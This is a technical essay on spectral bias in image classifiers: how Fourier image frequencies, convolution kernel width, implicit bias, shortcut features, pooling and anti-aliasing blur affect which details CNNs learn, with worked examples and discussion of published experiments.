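Take greyscale images 224 pixels wide, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let $w$ be a list of weights, one per pixel, that alternates between +1 and −1 from one column to the next. For an image $x$, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is the Fourier coefficient for the finest horizontal wave, with 112 cycles across the image, so no other frequency affects it.

Suppose the label is $\text{sign}(w\cdot x)$. If we blend one image into another in equal steps, the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ changes by the same amount at each step, so the label switches at most once. A non-constant two-class label can't vary less than this. The label is therefore a very smooth function of the image in the sense relevant to spectral bias, although it depends only on the finest detail.

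The opposite case is a version of the earlier classifier that uses only the mean brightness $m$ and assigns the label $\text{sign}(\cos(20m))$. A blur that preserves mean brightness doesn't change this label, but fading a plain black image to white switches it six times.

The table gives an example of each combination. The stripe score $s$ is the mean brightness of the +1 columns minus that of the −1 columns, which is $w\cdot x$ rescaled for convenience.

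| | Output varies slowly | Output varies rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest image frequency** | $\text{sign}(m-0.5)$ | $\text{sign}(\cos(20m))$ |
| **Highest image frequency** | $\text{sign}(s)$ | $\text{sign}(\cos(2000s))$ |

Spectral bias favours the left column over the right, but it doesn't by itself favour the top row over the bottom. We can show this exactly for a fully connected network in an idealised case where the images are spread evenly in all directions around mid-grey. The kernel that Basri and colleagues analyse depends only on the inner products between inputs, which don't change when we rotate the space of images. Some rotation turns the pattern that measures mean brightness into the one that measures stripes, so the network must learn the two labels in the left column equally fast.

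We can also see this by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. This changes the image frequencies, which depend on which pixels are neighbours, but a fully connected network learns the shuffled images just as well because its structure doesn't encode that information. A CNN does use it. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) points out that a convolution filters the image, not the function that the model computes. Convolution can therefore favour some image frequencies over others, but this effect is separate from spectral bias.

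Real stripes are harder to detect than the ones in this example. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel reverses the sign of $s$, and a zebra's stripes vary in direction and width. A CNN can handle changes in position by applying a stripe-shaped filter everywhere, keeping the positive responses and averaging them. The resulting score is no longer a simple weighted sum, but it still rises steadily as the stripes become more distinct. It is much closer to the left column of the table than to the parity function.

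A label can also vary rapidly across a collection of images and still be a smooth function of their pixels. Rahaman and colleagues illustrated this with points on a flower-shaped curve in a plane. They kept the target, a set of rapid waves along the curve, the same and varied only the number of petals. The network learned the waves more easily when the flower had more petals. A curve with many petals repeatedly moves in and out, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. Many researchers assume that photographs lie on a similarly folded surface. If they do, a slowly varying function of the pixels may be enough to produce a label that changes often along that surface.

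### Faint details take longer to learn

Photographs differ from each other much more in their coarse structure than in their fine detail, which helps a classifier learn coarse features sooner. In a linear classifier trained with squared error, the eigenvalue of each image component equals its power if the components are uncorrelated. Under the inverse-square law, a wave ten times finer than another has about a hundredth of its power, so the classifier learns it about a hundred times more slowly. The eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 used earlier could describe these two waves. This delay resembles spectral bias, but it comes from the statistics of the photographs rather than from how quickly the output varies.

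A useful feature can overcome the delay. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the classifier can use two uncorrelated components. The coarse one has power 1 and a correlation of 0.1 with the label, while the fine one has power 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9. If $P$ is a component's power and $\rho$ its correlation with the label, the typical size of its contribution to the output after $t$ steps is

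$$\rho\left(1-e^{-\eta P t}\right)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the coarse component contributes 0.063 after 10 steps and the fine component contributes 0.009. Their contributions are equal after about 118 steps, and by the end of training the fine component contributes nine times as much as the coarse one.

If both components instead predict the label perfectly, the coarse one removes most of the error before the fine one has much effect, and the fine one ends up supplying only about 1% of the output. So faint detail matters mainly when coarse structure leaves errors for it to correct. This agrees with the Carnegie Mellon group's interpretation of its shuffled-label experiment.

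In the first case, the classifier also needs a much larger weight on the fine component (9, compared with 0.1) because that component is so faint. The same small change to the pixels therefore moves the output 90 times as far if it affects the fine component instead of the coarse one. The function is simple but steep, so an attacker can easily change the classifier's answer.

This steepness may explain a result that seems to link the two kinds of frequency. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. They made the function simpler by smoothing the corner in each ReLU or, in a vision transformer, by scaling down the signals inside the network. They then fine-tuned the models and measured how much the class scores changed per unit of change in the low or high image frequencies.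 In a 50-layer CNN, the strongest smoothing reduced sensitivity to high frequencies by 35% and to low ones by 2%. In a 101-layer CNN, the reductions were 60% and 5%, though intermediate settings gave an uneven trend. In the transformer, moving from the largest scale to the smallest reduced sensitivity to high frequencies by 35% and to low ones by 18%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that simpler models prefer low-frequency features. This is probably because a classifier needs steep slopes to respond to faint features, and smoothing reduces steep slopes most. A preference for smooth functions can therefore discourage a classifier from using fine detail, but how much depends on how faint the detail is and how much the classifier needs it.

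### Where accurate classifiers vary most

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied function frequency in modern networks that classify photographs well. Their blending method compares paths between images of the same class with paths between images of different classes. They used 2,000 within-class paths and 9,000 between-class paths for CIFAR-10, and 50,000 and 1,000 respectively for ImageNet. For each path, they calculated the share of the output's Fourier magnitude that came from frequencies above one cycle every 20 steps.

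As the CIFAR-10 networks trained, their output came to vary more rapidly between classes and less rapidly within them. This difference also grew with anything that improved accuracy, including more training images, better architectures and training on altered copies of the images. The more accurate networks computed functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. This makes sense because a good classifier's output should be stable among frogs but change sharply somewhere between a frog and a truck.

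The pattern was less consistent on ImageNet. Variation between classes again increased during training, but variation within classes fell in some networks and rose more slowly in others. A ResNet-50 also varied more within classes whose images were more diverse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that this diversity explains the difference from CIFAR-10, because a diverse class needs a more complicated function.

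We can't tell from these measurements whether the networks used coarse or fine detail. Blending two photographs changes all their image frequencies at once, and the halfway images look like double exposures, which are rare in ordinary collections. But the researchers' label-noise method can separate the frequencies. They made the noise vary along one image frequency at a time, and a CIFAR-10 network fitted it most easily when that frequency was low but not zero.

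They offer three possible explanations. Training images may cover the low-frequency directions more densely, high-frequency components may be too weak, or convolution may favour low frequencies regardless of the data. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these. The second explanation would fit the linear example above, in which the network learns a weak component slowly even though the function it has to learn is simple.

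### Wider networks and function frequency

When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues widened two families of CNN, the wider networks fitted label noise of a given function frequency more readily. The extra parameters therefore weakened the spectral bias. But the more accurate networks still varied less within classes, so being able to learn a rapidly varying function didn't make them vary rapidly everywhere. Cao and colleagues' theory also predicts that wider networks can learn more of the rapidly varying components, though slowly.

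Hong and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that spectral bias increases with width. In their simplified ReLU network, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the fourth power of the number of units. But this ratio can grow without any particular frequency becoming harder to learn, because a wider network can also represent finer functions, which have the smallest eigenvalues.

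None of these results shows that wider networks rely more on fine image detail. A simple stripe detector such as $\text{sign}(s)$ needs no extra width, and a wider network can also use its extra capacity to fit coarse features. Extra capacity can help or harm performance on shifted data, depending largely on which features predict the training labels and how reliably they predict labels elsewhere.

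## How training and convolution select image frequencies

A fully connected network trained on evenly spread inputs learns broad brightness patterns and the finest stripes equally fast, so spectral bias doesn't favor either. Convolution can make a network favor one over the other. This effect is easiest to see in linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions such as ReLUs, because mathematicians can often work out exactly which solution their training reaches.

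### A preference for few frequencies

A linear network computes a weighted sum $\beta\cdot x$ of the pixels, however many layers it has, and the sign of that sum gives the label. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares fully connected linear networks with convolutional ones whose kernels are as wide as the input. Both can represent any weights $\beta$, so any difference between the classifiers they learn comes from training.

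They assumed that some weighted sum labels every training example correctly. Many others then do so too, and gradient descent has to settle on one of them. The weights keep growing throughout training, but their proportions converge. In a fully connected network of any depth, they converge to those of the smallest $\beta$ that satisfies $y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n\ge 1$ for every example $x_n$ with label $y_n=\pm1$. "Smallest" refers to the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A convolutional network with $L$ layers has to meet the same condition, but its training favours a small value of

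$$\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_k|\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2}$$

where $\hat\beta_k$ is the Fourier coefficient of $\beta$ at frequency $k$. With two layers, one convolutional and one fully connected, this is the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes (the $\ell_1$ norm), and the network converges to the minimum. For deeper networks the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where no small permitted change lowers the penalty to first order.

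Suppose two weighted sums satisfy the condition equally well. One has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, equal to 1, and the other has four, each equal to 0.4. The $\ell_2$ norm is the same whether we compute it from pixel weights or from suitably scaled Fourier coefficients, so we can compare all the penalties directly.

| Network | One coefficient of 1 | Four coefficients of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
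| Fully connected, any depth | 1 | 0.8 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers | 1 | 1.6 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 1 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 1 | 6.4 |

The fully connected network prefers the four small coefficients and the convolutional network prefers the single large one, more strongly as it gets deeper.

The difference arises because, by the convolution theorem, each convolution multiplies every frequency component by its own factor, so $\hat\beta_k$ is a product of $L$ factors, one per layer. Training favours small weights within the layers, and a product of size $b$ has the smallest sum of squared factors when each factor has size $b^{1/L}$. That sum is $L\,b^{2/L}$. For two layers it is proportional to $b$, so splitting a large coefficient into several small ones reduces the total much less than it would if the sum were proportional to $b^2$.

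The penalty is the same for high and low $k$. It favours using few frequencies, and the data determine which ones. Suppose the classes differ by 1 unit in the strength of one wave and by 0.625 units in each of four others. The two weighted sums above would then have the same margin. If the networks can combine all five waves freely, the solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm uses all of them, with a coefficient of 0.39 on the strongest and 0.24 on each of the rest. The solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm uses only the strongest. In photographs the strongest waves are usually coarse, and a finer wave needs a larger coefficient to contribute as much. The preference for few frequencies, by itself, therefore tends to discourage the use of fine detail unless that detail predicts the label much better.

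The proof also assumes an exponential loss, a training error that falls to zero, a single output, one-dimensional inputs that wrap around at the ends, and several quantities that converge in direction. Gunasekar and colleagues expect similar results for images and for the usual logistic loss, but point out that narrower kernels can change the bias. A later experiment supports the idea that architecture affects training even when it doesn't limit what a network can represent. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) started fully connected and convolutional linear networks from the same coefficients and found that gradient descent took them along different paths.

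Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the preference on CIFAR-10 in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. Linear networks scored only about 41%, so the training images were almost certainly not linearly separable and the theorem didn't strictly apply. The convolutional networks still concentrated on fewer frequencies than the fully connected ones. We can measure the spread by dividing the $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients by their $\ell_2$ norm, which gives a larger ratio when more frequencies share the weight. With one hidden layer, the ratio was 4.1 for the fully connected network and 2.9 for the full-width convolutional one. With three hidden layers, it was 3.9 and 2.7.

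They also hid a faint, class-specific signal in a random selection of frequencies in both the training and test images. When the signal occupied a fifth of the frequencies, the full-width convolutional network's accuracy rose from 42% to 70% and the fully connected network's from 41% to 53%. When they reduced the signal to a tenth of the frequencies without making it stronger, the convolutional network reached 80%, while the fully connected one fell to 45%. Networks with ReLUs showed the same pattern, so the preference probably isn't limited to linear networks.

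### Why the dominant frequencies are usually low

Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis studied how a convolutional network comes to use only a few image frequencies in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023). Their network has one convolutional layer, with a single kernel as large as the image, followed by a fully connected output layer. They start it from small random weights and train it in small steps to reduce the squared error.

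The average image of each class contains the relevant properties of the data. Pinson and colleagues stack these averages as the rows of a matrix (each scaled by how common its class is) and take its singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of patterns ordered by strength. Each pattern's right singular vector is an image, its left singular vector gives the amount of that image in each class, and its singular value gives the pattern's overall strength. For a small dataset of a circle, an octagon, a square and a star, the first patterns capture broad distinctions between the shapes and the later ones capture finer distinctions.

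Saxe and colleagues showed earlier that a two-layer fully connected linear network learns such patterns in stages, with the strongest first. Its first layer can line up with a whole pattern, so all the frequencies in that pattern grow together. A convolutional layer can only rescale waves and shift their positions, so each frequency grows at its own rate, depending on its strength in the pattern.

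For a simplified version with one output, let $a_k$ be the strength of frequency $k$ in the pattern, $u_k$ the convolutional layer's factor for that frequency, and $v_k$ the output layer's weight on it. While the output is still small,

$$\frac{du_k}{dt}=\eta\,a_k v_k,\qquad \frac{dv_k}{dt}=\eta\,a_k u_k$$

If both start at a small value $\epsilon$, their product, which is the network's Fourier coefficient, grows as $\epsilon^2 e^{2\eta a_k t}$. Suppose one frequency is twice as strong as another and $\epsilon=0.01$. When the stronger frequency's coefficient has grown from 0.0001 to 1, the weaker one's has reached only 0.01, so a twofold difference in the data has become a hundredfold difference in the network. If the weaker frequency has a tenth of the strength, as a wave ten times finer typically would, its coefficient grows by a factor of 2.5 while the other grows by a factor of 10,000.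 By then, little error remains to drive further growth in the weaker coefficient.

Pinson and colleagues call this a dominant frequency bias and suggest it could help explain why CNNs rely on shortcuts and texture. Their equations assume that images within a class hardly differ from their average, which is exactly true only if the images are identical. Photographs fit this assumption poorly, so the theory explains a tendency better than it predicts what a real classifier will learn.

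The dominant frequencies are low in most photograph collections because coarse waves have more power in each image and averaging across images weakens them less. A sky is usually at the top, so its broad brightness remains in a class average. A stripe may be light at a given pixel in one photograph and dark there in the next, so stripes tend to cancel. Averaging 5,000 images, the number per class in the CIFAR-10 training set, reduces a wave whose position varies randomly between images to about a seventieth of its amplitude.

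A sensor trace doesn't average out, because it affects the same pixels in every photograph from a given camera. If most of the pictures of one class come from one camera, a linear CNN can learn the trace even though it is faint and fine-grained. Zebra stripes vanish from the class average, so a linear CNN can hardly use them, but an ordinary CNN can detect them wherever they appear.

### Narrow kernels

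Practical CNNs mostly use small kernels, often 3 by 3 pixels. Caro and colleagues argue that these small kernels bias CNNs towards high frequencies, and that this bias explains why the adversarial perturbations that fool CNNs usually consist of fine detail.

By the uncertainty principle, a signal confined to a few positions can't also be confined to a few frequencies. In its simplest form, the principle is that the number of non-zero values times the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least the length of the signal. A filter with 3 weights on a row of 32 pixels must therefore have at least 11 non-zero coefficients. If the 3 weights are next to each other, as in a CNN, the Fourier transform is a quadratic polynomial evaluated at 32 points. It can be zero at no more than two of them, so at least 30 coefficients are non-zero.

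A narrow kernel must respond to a wide range of frequencies, but these need not be mainly high ones. The smoothing filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ is three pixels wide and has only about 8% of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range. Changing the weights to −¼, ½ and −¼ gives a filter of the same width with 92% of its energy there, and training could produce either filter.

The formal proof by Caro and colleagues doesn't show that narrower filters favor high frequencies over low ones. It uses an inequality under which a filter's energy outside a chosen set of positions and its energy outside a chosen band of frequencies can't both be very small. They choose the low frequencies as the band and conclude that a narrower filter must have more energy at high frequencies. If we choose the high frequencies instead, we can conclude by the same reasoning that a narrower filter must have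 more energy at low ones.

The proof's extension from one filter to a stack of filters is also wrong. It limits a network's share of low-frequency energy to at most the product of its layers' shares. In one counterexample, two smoothing filters applied in a row each have 92% of their energy in the lower half of the frequency range. The limit is therefore 85%, but the combined filter has over 98%. Stacking similar filters concentrates more of the energy in the band where each filter is already strongest.

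A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. A full-width kernel has a separate factor for every frequency, so training can strengthen the few that dominate the data, which are mostly low. A 3-by-3 kernel has only nine weights, so strengthening one frequency also strengthens many others. Because an image has many more high frequencies than low ones, a kernel that weighted them all equally would have about three quarters of its energy in the upper half of the frequency range. A narrow kernel is therefore likely to have more high-frequency energy than a wide one trained on the same photographs. This difference depends on the data as well as the kernel, because the wide kernel learns to favor low frequencies only if they dominate the photographs.

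### Kernel size, weight sharing and attacks

The experiments support this weaker version. Caro and colleagues trained linear networks with kernels between 3 and 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, then measured the share of energy in each network's weights $\beta$ that lay outside a central band of frequencies. This share was larger for narrower kernels, and the difference increased with depth.

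Narrow kernels also removed the preference for few frequencies. The ratio of $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ norm was 2.9 for the full-width convolutional network, 4.1 for the fully connected network, and 5.2 for the convolutional network with narrow kernels. By this measure, the narrow kernels used in practice spread weight over more frequencies than a fully connected network does, so we can't apply the theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues to ordinary CNNs.

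To test whether small windows were enough, Caro and colleagues trained locally connected networks, which use equally small windows but learn separate weights at each position instead of sharing them. These networks had much less high-frequency energy, so the effect requires both small windows and shared weights.

They also hid class-specific signals in the low, medium or high frequency band of CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the test accuracy of their linear networks with three hidden layers. Without a hidden signal, the linear networks scored between 35% and 41%.

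| | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow kernels, shared weights | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Narrow windows, separate weights | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Full-width kernels, shared weights | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the narrow-kernel network used the high-frequency shortcut well, and that shortcut's amplitude was a thousandth of the low-frequency one's. This is strong evidence that convolution makes high-frequency shortcuts easier to learn. But the network also used the medium band almost as well and the low band perfectly, which looks more like an ability to use the whole spectrum than a preference for high frequencies. Caro and colleagues matched the signal's strength in each band to the images' own content there, so the table doesn't show which band a network would choose if all three were available.

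The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extends the comparison to five datasets. It reports the half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, convolutional networks with narrow kernels had a higher half-power frequency than those with full-width kernels. Results on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain simple greyscale images, did not follow this pattern, which Caro and colleagues attribute to a lack of useful high-frequency information. These exceptions suggest that the abstract goes too far in describing the high-frequency attacks as independent of the training dataset.

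The same comparison gave similar results for adversarial attacks. Fourier transforms of the PGD perturbations that changed each network's answers showed that networks with narrow kernels had higher-frequency perturbations than those with full-width kernels or without shared weights. Among larger networks trained on ImageNet, purely convolutional ones had higher-frequency perturbations than vision transformers. In a ResNet-18, the perturbations were coarse and large early in training, then became finer and smaller.

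An attack's spectrum only roughly indicates which frequencies a network uses. For a linear classifier with two classes, the most efficient perturbation is proportional to the weights, but across the networks in the 2020 experiments, the rank correlation between the spectra of the perturbations and the weights was only 0.24 to 0.50. Caro and colleagues explain that an attacker can change the answer by exploiting only some of the features. Attacks also tend to exaggerate faint cues, because a classifier that uses them needs large weights on them. Changing the spectrum didn't protect the networks, as attacks succeeded on at least 99.7% of the images for every architecture in the 2020 comparison.

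### What small windows do without reference to frequency

Theorists have also studied why small windows help a network generalise at all. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) analysed two-layer ReLU networks in which each hidden unit takes small patches of the image as input. Their analysis relies on the fact that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't stay at a solution where the loss curves more sharply than $2/\eta$. In practice, training often ends up close to this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

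Under the limit, a hidden unit can have very large weights only if it responds to very few patches. A network that memorises its training images needs such units, each responding to a patch that occurs in only one image. Memorisation is therefore hard when patches resemble each other and easy when each image contains something unique. Liang and colleagues prove a result for each case. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and patches that are small compared with the input, their bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. Fully connected networks have no useful guarantee in the same setting. But if every training example with a non-zero label contains a patch of maximal length that appears nowhere else, a network can fit any labels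 and still satisfy the limit.

Photographs seem to be a favourable case. In ten million 3-by-3 colour patches from CIFAR-10, three of the 27 directions accounted for 90% of the variance, whereas the full images required more than a hundred. When Liang and colleagues added noise to the labels, a network with 3-by-3 windows mostly did not fit the noise, while a fully connected network of the same width did.

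Liang and colleagues call weight sharing non-essential and prove a similar result without it. This doesn't contradict the finding that the high-frequency effect requires weight sharing, because they studied how much worse a network does on new images from the same source and made no claim about frequency. A network that identifies zebras by their stripes generalises well by that standard as long as all the zebras in the new images, and nothing else, have stripes.

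The three main directions in their measurement are probably overall brightness and slow changes across the patch, because each update to a hidden unit's weights is a combination of the patches that activate it, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. That would push a small kernel towards smoothing filters during training, which is the opposite of the uncertainty argument's conclusion about narrow kernels. The errors on different images can cancel this push if brightness doesn't help to predict the label, so the outcome again depends on which features predict the labels.

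### Why an early shortcut persists

Experiments on artificial data suggest that a network usually keeps using the frequencies it used first, though in principle it could drop them when it learns something better.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) replaced images with lists of +1s and −1s so that they could control how hard each feature was to learn. The core feature, a function of some of the entries, always gave the correct label. The spurious feature, a simpler function of other entries, agreed with the label in a chosen proportion of examples. In one version both were parity functions, and the spurious one depended on 4 entries and the core one on 10. Another version used staircase functions, which a network can learn one step at a time because each step builds on the one before. The main experiments used a two-layer network 100 units wide, trained on fresh examples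 at every training step so that it could not memorise a fixed training set.

Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations both delayed learning of the core feature. The delay was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then increased sharply. Given enough training, the network still learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature predicted the label correctly 99% of the time. But it learned the two features with largely separate groups of hidden units, and the units that had learned the spurious feature kept it. The weights connecting those units to the output also stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong, probably because a network that fits its training examples has little error left to shrink them. Qiu and colleagues report similar behaviour on composite pictures, including some that join a photograph of a vehicle to a handwritten digit.

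*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can come to rely entirely on a shortcut. Each input in the paper's model is a list of $d$ entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them to learn the rule. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share $\lambda$ of examples. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers together on fresh batches of examples with the logistic loss.

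The network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially from the start, while it learns XOR slowly at first because XOR depends on a combination of inputs. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples correctly and confidently, they produce hardly any error, and learning of the XOR rule stalls. As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions, even though the network has seen about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

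A short calculation shows how much depends on the exceptions. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ influences training in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$. A classifier that uses only the shortcut does best with a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ on ordinary examples and the negative of that on the exceptions. Each ordinary example then has influence $\lambda$, and each exception has influence $1-\lambda$. Averaged over all examples, the remaining push towards a feature that is always right is

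$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

compared with ½ at the start of training. If 10% of the examples are exceptions, this is 0.18, so the core feature still receives about a third of the original push. With 0.1% exceptions it is 0.002, or one part in 250.

The proof assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$, so it covers only cases where exceptions become extremely rare. It also requires small initial weights, large batches and a learning rate within a certain range. When $\lambda$ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests the network eventually learns XOR but keeps the shortcut. That agrees with the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, who held the share of exceptions fixed and trained for longer.

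The two groups found different orders of learning. In the XOR model, the network clearly learned the shortcut first, but with staircase functions it learned parts of both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues warn that when a network learns both together, methods that identify shortcuts from what it learns early can fail.

Neither kind of artificial data has an image frequency. A network relies on the shortcut because it can read the shortcut directly from the input. In photographs, it can read both a patch of yellow grass and a fixed sensor trace almost as directly. The grass has an advantage because its signal is much stronger, but narrow shared kernels reduce that advantage.

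## Pooling and downsampling

The linear networks in these proofs keep the image at full size, but ordinary CNNs shrink it. Each convolution layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, or feature maps, and a typical ResNet halves their height and width five times. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph ends up as a stack of 7-by-7 grids, which can hold waves of at most three cycles across the picture. ResNets use finer detail than that, so the detail must reach the last layers in some other form, and the downsampling steps help to convert it.

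### How a fine wave becomes a coarse one

The simplest way to shrink a feature map is subsampling, which keeps only every second value in each direction. A convolution with a stride of two also subsamples, because it computes its weighted sum only at every second position.

Take a row of 16 values that contains seven cycles of a wave, $x_n=\cos(2\pi\cdot 7n/16)$. Keeping only the even positions $n=2m$ gives

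$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 7\cdot 2m}{16}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi m-\frac{2\pi m}{8}\right)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi m}{8}\right)$$

The term $2\pi m$ drops out because it is a whole number of turns. The new row of eight values contains one cycle, and a row that had one cycle before subsampling would give the same eight values. This is aliasing, in which a high frequency appears as a lower one because the samples are too far apart. A row of eight values can hold at most four cycles, so subsampling turns five cycles into three, six into two and seven into one.

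Engineers prevent aliasing by removing the high frequencies before they subsample. Averaging each value with its right-hand neighbour multiplies the amplitude of a wave of $k$ cycles by $\cos(\pi k/16)$. The false coarse wave produced by seven cycles therefore keeps about 19.5% of its former amplitude, while a genuine wave of one cycle keeps 98%. Average pooling over pairs applies this average and then subsamples. Longer filters suppress more of the aliasing but also weaken waves that the shorter row could have represented. The table shows how much of each wave's amplitude remains.

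| Filter before subsampling | 1 cycle | 3 cycles | 5 cycles (appears as 3) | 7 cycles (appears as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two points, equal weights | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.195 |
| Three points, weights 1, 2, 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Five points, weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

### What each operation does to stripes

The finest possible wave alternates between $+a$ and $-a$. It could be a stripe pattern in the picture, measured relative to the average brightness, or the output of a stripe-detecting filter as it slides across the stripes. The table shows what remains of this wave after halving the row in different ways, and what changes if the stripes move by one pixel.

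| Operation | Output | Output after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every second value | $a$ everywhere | $-a$ everywhere |
| Average pooling | 0 | 0 |
| Max pooling | $a$ everywhere | $a$ everywhere |
| ReLU, then keep every second value | $a$ everywhere | 0 |
| ReLU, then average pooling | $a/2$ everywhere | $a/2$ everywhere |

Average pooling by itself removes the stripes completely. Max pooling keeps them because

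$$\max(u,v)=\frac{u+v}{2}+\frac{|u-v|}{2}$$

Max pooling is average pooling plus a measure of how much neighbouring values differ. This difference term is never negative, so it can't cancel across the image, and it is largest where the fine detail is strongest. A ReLU is similar because it equals $u/2+|u|/2$. In both operations, the second term rectifies the signal by turning swings in either direction into positive values.

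Averaging removes a stripe cue only if no rectifying step comes before it. In most CNNs a ReLU follows the first convolution, so the averaging usually comes too late. Pooling after rectification turns fine texture into a coarse signal of the texture's strength. On a picture of a zebra, for example, a stripe filter followed by a ReLU and pooling produces a broad bright patch over the animal's flank, which is coarse enough to survive in a 7-by-7 grid.

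After this conversion, the patch over the flank is a low-frequency pattern, so the effect isn't aliasing and no later blur can undo it. The conversion may also partly explain why max pooling replaced the average pooling of early CNNs. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) notes that max pooling tends to give better accuracy on new images, although average pooling is less affected by small movements of the image.

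### Where to put the blur

In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Richard Zhang (2019) set out to fix a different problem: moving a photograph by a single pixel can change a CNN's answer. Max pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row moves by one position the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang pointed out that max pooling is really two operations, a maximum at every position and then subsampling, and that only the subsampling causes this instability. His method, BlurPool, puts a blur between them:

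1. Take the maximum over each window, moving the window one position at a time.
2. Blur each channel with fixed weights, such as ¼, ½ and ¼ in each direction.
3. Keep every second value.

One version of the row now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and the other gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two outputs are now much closer together. For a convolution with stride two, step 1 becomes a convolution at every position followed by a ReLU. For average pooling, the blur replaces the average.

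On ImageNet, Richard Zhang measured consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same label. The five-point blur raised a ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. The accuracy gain surprised him because a blur discards information. Accuracy improved in all nine networks he tested, though the five-point blur added almost nothing to AlexNet's. Azulay and Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), found the effect on stability relatively small under their own test procedures. For images unlike those seen in training, a one-pixel shift could still change the blurred network's top answer up to 20% of the time.

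BlurPool doesn't remove the alternating stripes from the earlier example, because the maximum turns them into a constant $a$ before the blur, and blurring a constant doesn't change it. In the convolution version, the ReLU and the blur give $a/2$ regardless of the stripes' position, whereas ordinary subsampling would give $a$ or 0 depending on that position. If a network identifies zebras by their stripes, BlurPool could make that cue more consistent and so easier to use. Blurring before the maximum would remove the stripes. Zhang tried this order on CIFAR-10 with a seven-point filter. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.6%, and consistency fell slightly.

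Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, put the blur directly after the convolution instead, before the ReLU. With this order the alternating stripes cancel, unless an earlier layer has already rectified them. They added blurs only where a network couldn't learn its own. A 1-by-1 kernel can't learn to blur as a 7-by-7 kernel can, because it multiplies every frequency by the same factor. ResNets use 1-by-1 kernels with stride two in some of their skip connections, the side paths that carry a block's input past its main convolutions.

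The results fit this reasoning. A ResNet-50 scored 76.5% on ImageNet without extra blurs and 77.15% with a three-point blur in those skip connections. Blurring the first layer, which has 7-by-7 kernels, slightly lowered accuracy, and heavy blurring before and after every convolution reduced it to about 61%. The best combination reached 77.5%. EfficientNet-B0, a CNN that already has 3-by-3 kernels at the critical places, gained only 0.25 points.

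Blurring everywhere greatly reduces performance, which suggests that networks need high frequencies inside their feature maps. The sharp corner in a ReLU creates some of these frequencies, which are absent from the input image, so blurring the image would not prevent aliasing in deeper layers.

### Cutting the spectrum exactly

A short blur always leaves some aliasing. Three later methods avoid it by working on the Fourier transform of each feature map.

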